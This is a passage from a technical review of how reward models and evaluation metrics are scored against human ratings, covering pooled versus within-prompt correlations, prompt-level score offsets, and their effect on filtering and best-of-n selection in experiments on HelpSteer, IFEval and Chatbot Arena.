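If the first system's advantage in the scores is larger on the unrated prompts than on the rated ones, the rated prompts were probably unfavourable to that system, so the formula adjusts the human estimate upwards. A constant bias towards one system cancels because it appears in both $\bar{f}_U$ and $\bar{f}_L$. The estimate is therefore correct on average for any fixed λ, however biased the metric is.

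With the best λ and many unrated prompts, the variance falls by a fraction $r^2$, where r is the correlation across prompts between the differences in ratings and in scores. This fraction, averaged over all pairs of systems, is the squared-correlation measure described earlier, called the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. The reported average correlations of 0.17 to 0.25 correspond to savings of at least 3% to 6% for a typical metric. In resampling experiments on the six data sets, the ratio correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the number of annotations that each metric actually saved.

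Gao, Sicilia and Shi also compared the measures by how many pairs of metrics each one separates with statistical significance.

| Measure | Japanese to English, 2023 (595 pairs) | Czech to Ukrainian, 2024 (300 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| System-level Pearson | 389 | 234 |
| System-level Spearman | 266 | 208 |
| System-level Kendall | 272 | 197 |
| Soft pairwise accuracy | 338 | 225 |
| Saving ratio | 500 | 247 |
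| Within-prompt Pearson | 506 | 256 |
| Pooled Pearson | 483 | 225 |
| Group-by-system Pearson | 468 | 229 |
| Pairwise Difference Pearson | 483 | 237 |

Soft pairwise accuracy separated more pairs than the two system-level rank coefficients on all six data sets, but fewer than system-level Pearson. The saving ratio was the best system-level measure and came close to the within-prompt correlation. When the authors recalculated the rankings using 100 to 1,000 prompts, the saving ratio was also the most stable system-level measure, although the pooled correlation and Pairwise Difference Pearson were often slightly more stable.

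These results don't show which measure is right. A pooled correlation can be stable because the same prompt levels appear in every sample. The comparisons kept the set of systems fixed, so they don't show whether the rankings of metrics would hold for other systems. The authors caution that the saving ratio can't replace the other measures, since it measures something different.

### Reward models as the data points

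Researchers can also correlate across reward models to find out which test best predicts how useful a reward model is for training. Frick and colleagues did this with nine reward models in a project called Preference Proxy Evaluations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. For each prompt, the response that a reward model scored highest became the chosen response, and one at a random rank became the rejected response. The researchers then used Direct Preference Optimization to tune a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine tuned models with each other and with three unmodified ones, casting 12,190 votes in six days.

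The Arena score in the last column comes from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes. The untuned Llama scored 1178.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Spearman over 20 language models | Arena score after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
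| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of the tuned model's Arena score, with a Pearson correlation of 0.71 in the table. The Spearman and Kendall correlations over language models had almost no relation to the Arena score, and the Pearson correlation for the Spearman figures was −0.05. Tuning with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the best of the nine reward models at ranking language models, gave a model that did no better than the original.

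This makes sense because, when the training data were built, each reward model had to choose among 16 responses that the same language model had written to the same prompt, so recognising the style of a stronger system didn't help. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues' summary of their own project, suggests that accuracy may suit tasks that rank responses, such as training, and that Spearman correlation may suit tasks that rank models, such as evaluation.

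However, these correlations are based on only nine data points. Their approximate 95% intervals, 0.08 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.71 and −0.69 to 0.63 for the one of −0.05, overlap widely. The correlation for accuracy rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave most weight to the kinds of prompt on which each reward model did worst. They suggest that a language model exploits such weak spots during training, but with this many measures and prompt categories to choose from, the highest correlation is partly due to luck.

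The experiment also covers only one starting model and one training method, which learns from fixed pairs of responses rather than from new ones written during training. Each data point in its Spearman correlations is a language model. The results therefore support using within-prompt accuracy rather than system-level correlation to choose a reward model for training, but the experiment did not test the pooled correlation over single responses.

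## When differences between prompts carry real information

Within-prompt measures ignore differences in average score between prompts, but a filter that chooses among responses to many prompts depends on them. Training on preferences between responses to the same prompt does not constrain these differences, but they may still be informative. For example, if all four answers to a difficult prompt are bad, a reward model that has learned to recognize bad answers may give them all low scores. Subtracting the prompt's average score would then remove accurate information about their quality.

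### Measuring a selection directly

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give the name Poolwise to the protocol behind the earlier filtering example with 1,512 responses. It needs a pool of responses with a score and an external quality rating for each, and the number K of responses to keep. One keeps the K responses with the highest scores, whichever prompts they answer, and calculates their average rating:

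$$U = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in S} u_i$$

Here S is the set of kept responses and $u_i$ is the rating of response i. In the main analysis, K is 30% of the pool. The protocol breaks ties by a fixed rule that doesn't use the ratings, and reports within-prompt accuracy separately. Confidence intervals come from resampling prompts and repeating the whole selection each time.

If a second scoring method produces a different set of the same size, U changes by the fraction of responses replaced, multiplied by the difference in average rating between the responses that enter and those that leave.

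A selection based on scores can fall short of the best possible one because it takes too many responses from the wrong prompts, or because the scores order the responses within a prompt wrongly. Suppose that two responses will be kept. The responses to one prompt, from highest to lowest score, have ratings of 4, 3 and 4, and those to another have 2, 3 and 1. If the two highest scores belong to the top-scored response for each prompt, the kept pair has an average rating of 3. Taking the two top-scored responses to the first prompt instead would give 3.5, and choosing by the ratings themselves would give 4. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski call the gap between 3 and 3.5 allocation headroom and the gap between 3.5 and 4 ordering headroom. A per-prompt offset can change only how many responses are taken from each prompt.

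### Removing the prompt levels of six reward models

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested what the levels contribute by removing them from the scores of six reward models. For each of the 378 HelpSteer prompts, they generated 12 additional responses with two small language models. They scored these responses with each reward model and subtracted the average from that model's scores for the four rated responses. This leaves the order within every prompt unchanged.

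| Reward model | Average rating of kept set, raw scores | After centring | Share of set replaced | Average rating of responses entering | Average rating of responses leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.27 | 2.94 | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.24 | 2.98 | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 3.20 | 3.06 | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.28 | 3.13 | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 |
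| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.33 | 3.20 | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.31 | 3.25 | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 |

Centring lowered the average rating of the kept responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale, and all six intervals exclude zero. The average also fell at every other retention rate tested, from 10% to 70%. After centring, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 kept responses came from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses, and 28 to 91 more came from the third with the worst-rated responses.

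Most of the shortfall from the best possible selection, which averages 3.73, was due to allocation, meaning how many responses were taken from each prompt. With raw scores, better allocation could have added 0.36 to 0.48 points, while better ordering within prompts could have added only 0.035 to 0.055. However, the best allocation is based on the human ratings, so no reward model could be expected to match it.

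The size of the loss depends on how one estimates the prompt's level. The generated responses were two to three times as long as the rated ones, so their average score may differ from the level of the rated responses for reasons unrelated to quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also subtracted the average of the other three rated responses, which gives the same order as subtracting the average of all four. The loss was then 0.14 to 0.15 points for the three models trained on preferences and 0.19 to 0.21 for the three trained on ratings. With the generated responses, the models trained on preferences had lost at least about as much as those trained on ratings. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the levels are useful, but it doesn't establish which training method produces more useful levels.

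Raw scores are also hard to improve on. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used half of the prompts to choose how much of the level to subtract, the best amount was zero for every model except Tulu-3-8B-RM, for which it was 10% on one of the halves. Weighting the level and the deviation from it separately changed the average rating on new prompts by only −0.01 to +0.02.

The result largely held on two other collections. RoSE has 500 news articles with eight summaries each, and measures the share of a reference summary's key content that each summary contains. Centring lowered this share for five of the six models, by up to 0.052, and four of the intervals excluded zero. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. With six generated responses per prompt, centring lowered the pass rate of the kept set for all six models, by 0.059 to 0.107.

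### How good the levels have to be

The earlier formula for the pooled Pearson correlation shows when prompt levels are worth keeping. Centred scores have a correlation of $r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{1-p_h}$ with the raw ratings. Raw scores do better than this if

$$r_{\text{between}} > r_{\text{within}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p_h}{p_h}}\;\frac{1-\sqrt{1-p_s}}{\sqrt{p_s}}$$

For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on HelpSteer, about 67% of the score variance and 45% of the rating variance lie between prompts, as raw fractions. With the model's within-prompt correlation of 0.45, the threshold for the correlation between prompts' average scores and average ratings is 0.26. The measured values were well above that, at 0.40 to 0.58 for the scorers tested. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.34 after centring, which matches the measured fall in pooled Spearman correlation from 0.45 to 0.34.

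So levels can be worth keeping even if they contain a lot of variance unrelated to quality. They are less useful when people's ratings hardly differ between prompts, because the threshold rises as $p_h$ falls.

### What the agreement about prompts consists of

The figures of 0.40 to 0.58 overstate how well reward models recognise prompts that tend to get good responses, because each prompt's average score and average rating come from the same four responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore split each prompt's responses in half, taking the average score from one half and the average rating from the other. The correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.31. On HelpSteer2, it fell from between 0.36 and 0.55 to within 0.08 of zero, as one would expect if ratings there are no more alike for responses to the same prompt than for responses to different prompts.

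Averages of two ratings are noisy, so a correlation of 0.22 to 0.31 understates the underlying relationship. On HelpSteer, the average ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.38. If the errors in the two halves are independent, dividing by √0.38 gives a correlation of roughly 0.36 to 0.50 between a model's average scores and the prompts' underlying rating levels.

In the test that replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, the correlation between average scores and average ratings fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. This suggests that the agreement depends on the reward model receiving the actual prompt, and that features of the responses alone, such as length or fluency, explain little of it. However, the fixed instruction may also produce inputs unlike those in training, which could account for part of the fall.

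The prompt alone isn't enough to explain its average score. When every HelpSteer2 prompt got the same polite but empty reply, the reply's scores correlated with the prompts' usual average scores at between −0.30 and 0.40, depending on which of the six models scored it. Differences in average score between prompts therefore seem to come mostly from how well the actual responses fit the prompt.

The rating of one response also seems to carry information about other responses to the same prompt. For all 18 scorers tested on HelpSteer, after accounting for a response's own rating, its score rose by 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in the rating of another response to the same prompt. One reason may be that a single annotator's rating is unreliable, so a second response's rating adds information about how well the prompt was answered.

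### Training with correct, permuted and missing prompt averages

Centring changes a model's scores after training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested whether it helps to teach the model each prompt's average rating during training. They trained three versions of the same network on ratings, changing only the part of the squared-error loss that concerns the prompt's average. One version used the correct average for each prompt, one used the average of another prompt chosen at random, and one omitted that part of the loss.

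The experiment used 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each for training and 1,123 other prompts for testing. Each version and size had five runs with different random seeds, with the same starting weights and data order across versions.

| Size | Average used in training | Within-prompt accuracy | Average rating of kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | Correct | 0.753 | 3.345 |
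| | Permuted | 0.747 | 3.234 |
| | Omitted | 0.761 | 3.226 |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Correct | 0.734 | 3.297 |
| | Permuted | 0.737 | 3.175 |
| | Omitted | 0.742 | 3.202 |

At both sizes, the network trained without prompt averages had the highest within-prompt accuracy. But at 1.7 billion parameters, the responses it kept were rated 0.118 points lower (interval 0.072 to 0.160) than those kept by the network trained on correct averages. At the smaller size, the difference was 0.095 points. The network trained on correct averages did better with all five seeds. Random selection would give a rating of 2.85 and perfect selection 3.81, so 0.118 points is about 12% of the possible gain.

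Permuted averages contain no information about the prompts they are attached to, so a network can do no better than predict the same average for every prompt. A network trained on them is therefore close to one trained to have no prompt levels. At 1.7 billion parameters, it selected about as well as the network whose prompt levels training did not constrain.

In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained the three versions on HelpSteer2 pairs, then centred the scores by subtracting each prompt's level, which they estimated from generated responses. The loss for the network trained without averages contains only differences within a pair, as in preference training, so it leaves these levels free. Centring still reduced the average rating of that network's kept set from 3.18 to 3.02. This is direct evidence that a level can track quality when nothing in the loss requires it to,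 although the use of generated responses may account for some of the fall.

Training on the right levels helped more. In the same experiment, the network trained on correct averages selected responses rated 0.180 points higher than those selected by a Bradley-Terry network, although their within-prompt accuracies differed by only 0.013. This gain occurred even though HelpSteer2's ratings have almost no shared prompt level. By chance, some pairs contain two good responses and others two bad ones, and the network can learn to distinguish them from the pair's average.

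Both experiments used small networks and tested the kept sets against ratings from HelpSteer. If HelpSteer's annotators were stricter on some topics than others, a network trained on their averages could learn the same pattern and score higher on the test because of it.

### Easy prompts and the purpose of the filter

On IFEval, all six responses passed the check for 218 of the 541 prompts and all six failed for 54, so a selection can raise its pass rate by taking more responses to easy prompts. That may suit someone who wants examples of correct answers, but a model trained on them would see fewer of the difficult tasks it most needs to learn. Centring spreads the selection more evenly over prompts but brings in weaker responses.

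Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried to measure the effect on a trained model. They selected 30% of a training pool by raw scores and 30% by centred scores, then used each set for preference training on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The two sets shared a little under half of their examples. Neither of the two judges clearly preferred one of the resulting models, as each judge favoured one in only 51% of comparisons. Both models also won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the untrained model, so training produced hardly any improvement that a better filter could increase. The judges were also unreliable. In one version of the experiment, swapping the order of the two answers left the verdict unchanged for only 22% to 27% of prompts with one judge and 8% to 12% with the other. The test therefore establishes neither a benefit for later training nor that the two filters are equally good.

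### Reliable rankings and valid ones

A separate argument for pooling is based on the stability of its results. Gao and colleagues examined the reliability of their 12 combinations of grouping and coefficient. Their 32 metrics included 18 language-model judges, which differed in the model, the rating scale and the number of ratings averaged. The 30 evaluation sets covered summaries, stories, dialogue, translation and descriptions of data.

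For each measure, they tested every pair of metrics for a significant difference in correlation and averaged the p-values. A low average means the measure distinguishes metrics well. They also split the inputs of each set into random halves 1,000 times, ranked the metrics on each half and calculated Kendall's τ between the two rankings. A high value means the ranking hardly depends on which inputs are in the test.

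| Design | p-value, Pearson | p-value, Spearman | p-value, Kendall | Agreement of halves, Pearson | Agreement of halves, Spearman | Agreement of halves, Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.125 | 0.774 | 0.770 | 0.753 |
| Within-prompt | 0.128 | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.768 | 0.738 | 0.739 |
| Group-by-system | 0.168 | 0.180 | 0.192 | 0.653 | 0.643 | 0.618 |
| System-level | 0.136 | 0.339 | 0.381 | 0.698 | 0.485 | 0.486 |

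The pooled Pearson correlation came first in both tests. In ranking stability, however, it was barely ahead of the within-prompt Pearson correlation (0.774 compared with 0.768), and the 30 sets come from only six collections. The within-prompt version gave the more stable ranking on three of the four aspects of quality in SummEval. In one dialogue set, where people judged whether a reply used a given fact, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of −0.08 under pooling, compared with 0.34 within prompts and 0.61 at the system level.

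Even a clear lead on both of Gao and colleagues' tests would not settle which measure to use. If a copy of a metric adds a random offset to its scores, with the same offset for every response to a given prompt, the copy and the original still rank the responses to each prompt identically. In a large enough test, however, the copy will have a lower pooled correlation in both halves of the data. Both tests count this in favour of pooling, even though the two metrics are equally good for best-of-n sampling. Similarly, a sentinel metric that predicts only how difficult a sentence is to translate could consistently outrank BLEU across halves of the data.

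If the purpose is filtering, the copy with offsets really is worse, and a measure should score it lower. A useful measure must be stable, but stability doesn't show that it suits a given use. Part of pooling's stability comes from using many more comparisons, which is harmless. Gao and colleagues' results don't separate this from the effect of prompt levels, and they write that the right measure depends on the scenario and that their study is empirical, without a theoretical analysis.

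The third test concerned how finely a judge grades. Averaging up to ten ratings from the same language model gives more distinct scores, which should make the judge agree more with people, at least until it grades as finely as they do. Most correlations rose, but the system-level ones and those using Kendall's coefficient barely changed.

### Attempts to make scores comparable

Some researchers try to build the comparability into the reward model. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained one on real conversations between users and chatbots instead of on preference pairs. They used a language model to sort each user's next message by level of satisfaction, from rejecting the answer to being explicitly pleased with it. In a sample of 10,000 messages, about 82% gave no clear feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. Peng and colleagues therefore also counted relevant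 follow-up questions as mild approval. After leaving out unclear cases, they had about 186,000 responses labeled from 1 to 4.

The reward model estimates three probabilities for each response, namely that its label y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score for an input x, which contains the conversation and the response, is

$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y > k \mid x)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 2.8. The loss compares these probabilities with the label of a single response, so it increases when the scores for a prompt are too high or too low overall. Unlike squared error, the loss doesn't assume that the steps between labels are equal.

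Peng and colleagues tested comparability on 948 new responses, each labelled positive or negative. They measured how often a positive response scored higher than a negative one, usually to a different prompt. Their model did clearly better than reward models trained on preferences. This measure is a pooled pairwise accuracy, so if users complain more often about answers to programming questions, a model could do well by giving all of those answers low scores. The test labels also came from the same kind of users and automatic sorting as their model's training labels, which gave it an advantage over the others.

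The advantage disappeared on independent ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski included WildReward-8B in their HelpSteer test, where its kept set had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of 3.20 to 3.33 for the other six models. Centring lowered that average by 0.165 points, which was also within the range of drops for the other models. Evidently, scores can be comparable across prompts as measures of user satisfaction without being comparable as measures of helpfulness as annotators rate it.

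*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) reports that one can partly predict, from a prompt alone, the average reward that existing reward models will give a language model's responses. The paper calls this somewhat surprising and suggests two explanations. Reward models usually learn from many prompts with few responses each, so using a single scale for all prompts may help them generalise. Alternatively, some responses, such as refusals, may get low rewards in the training data whatever the prompt, which would give all prompts a common reference point. That reference point would be unreliable, though, because people often prefer a refusal when the request is harmful.

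A prompt's score level can be predictable without being meaningful. If a reward model added two points to every response to a cooking prompt, the offset would be perfectly predictable but unrelated to quality.

The paper uses its predictions for routing, which means choosing a language model to answer a prompt before any model has responded. The router predicts the average reward of each candidate model's responses and picks the model with the highest prediction. These predictions all concern the same prompt, so an arbitrary offset in that prompt's rewards cancels, as in best-of-n sampling. Successful routing shows that the predictions distinguish between language models, as the paper argues, but it does not show whether rewards are comparable across prompts.

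### Why a pooled correlation is an imperfect stand-in for selection

A developer who wants to filter a data set might choose the reward model with the highest pooled correlation. This would have worked on HelpSteer, where ranking the six models by pooled Spearman correlation, from ArmoRM (0.54) to Tulu-3-8B-RM (0.39), gives the same order as ranking them by the average rating of the responses they keep.

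Rank correlation and selection quality can differ, because a selection depends only on which responses are above the cut-off. Suppose ten responses have ratings from 1 to 10. Model P puts the best three on top in the right order and reverses the other seven. Model Q ranks the responses correctly, except that it puts those rated 5, 6 and 7 above those rated 8, 9 and 10. If the top three are selected, P picks the best three responses and Q picks none of them, although Q has the higher rank correlation.

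| Reward model | Pooled Spearman | Average rating, 3 of 10 kept | Average rating, 6 of 10 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.32 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| Q | 0.67 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

Q has the higher correlation, but P is far better if one keeps three responses and worse if one keeps six. A single correlation can't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how many responses one keeps.

If scores and ratings followed a joint normal distribution, Pearson's coefficient r would be enough to predict the gain from keeping the top 30% by score, which would raise the average rating by 1.16 × r standard deviations. On HelpSteer, ArmoRM's scores explain about 40% of the variance in ratings, a correlation of 0.63, and the ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.92. The formula predicts an average rating of 3.50 for the kept set, but the actual average is 3.33. Ratings stop at 4, which limits the gain more than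 a normal distribution would.

The disagreement is clear in HelpSteer2, where Modrzejewski and Radzikowski centred each score by subtracting the score of the other response to the same prompt.

| Reward model | Pooled Spearman, raw | Pooled Spearman, centred | Average rating kept, raw | Average rating kept, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.40 | 0.43 | 3.47 | 3.44 |
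| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 3.40 | 3.39 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.32 | 0.35 | 3.42 | 3.24 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.35 | 0.36 | 3.38 | 3.25 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.43 | 3.54 | 3.30 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.30 | 0.29 | 3.35 | 3.19 |

For four of the six models, centring raised the correlation with the human ratings and lowered the quality of the kept set. The changes for the two Skywork models are too small to mean much, but Tulu-3-8B-RM lost 0.18 points. This is probably because a centred score depends only on the gap between two responses. A mediocre response paired with a terrible one gets a high centred score, while two excellent responses to the same prompt both score near zero and may not be kept.

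Within-prompt accuracy is also imperfect, though not a bad guide. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose among nine scorers on one half of the HelpSteer prompts and tested the choice on the other half. Choosing by the average rating of the kept set gave a result 0.040 points higher than choosing by within-prompt accuracy. This small gain came entirely from one half, where the two methods picked different scorers. The gain disappeared without the 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. These prompts don't count towards within-prompt accuracy, but a filter must still keep or discard their responses.

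Measuring the selection takes no more data than a pooled correlation, since both require ratings and scores for the same pool of responses. The measurement should use the retention rate planned for the real filter and a pool with a similar mix of prompts. A fixed score threshold needs a separate check, because the share of responses it keeps can change with the data. On HelpSteer, thresholds that kept 30% of the responses on one half of the prompts kept 26% to 35% on the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same thresholds kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. The kept HelpSteer2 responses still had average ratings of 3.19 to 3.37, about as high as on HelpSteer, so the larger share may partly reflect better responses in the newer data set.
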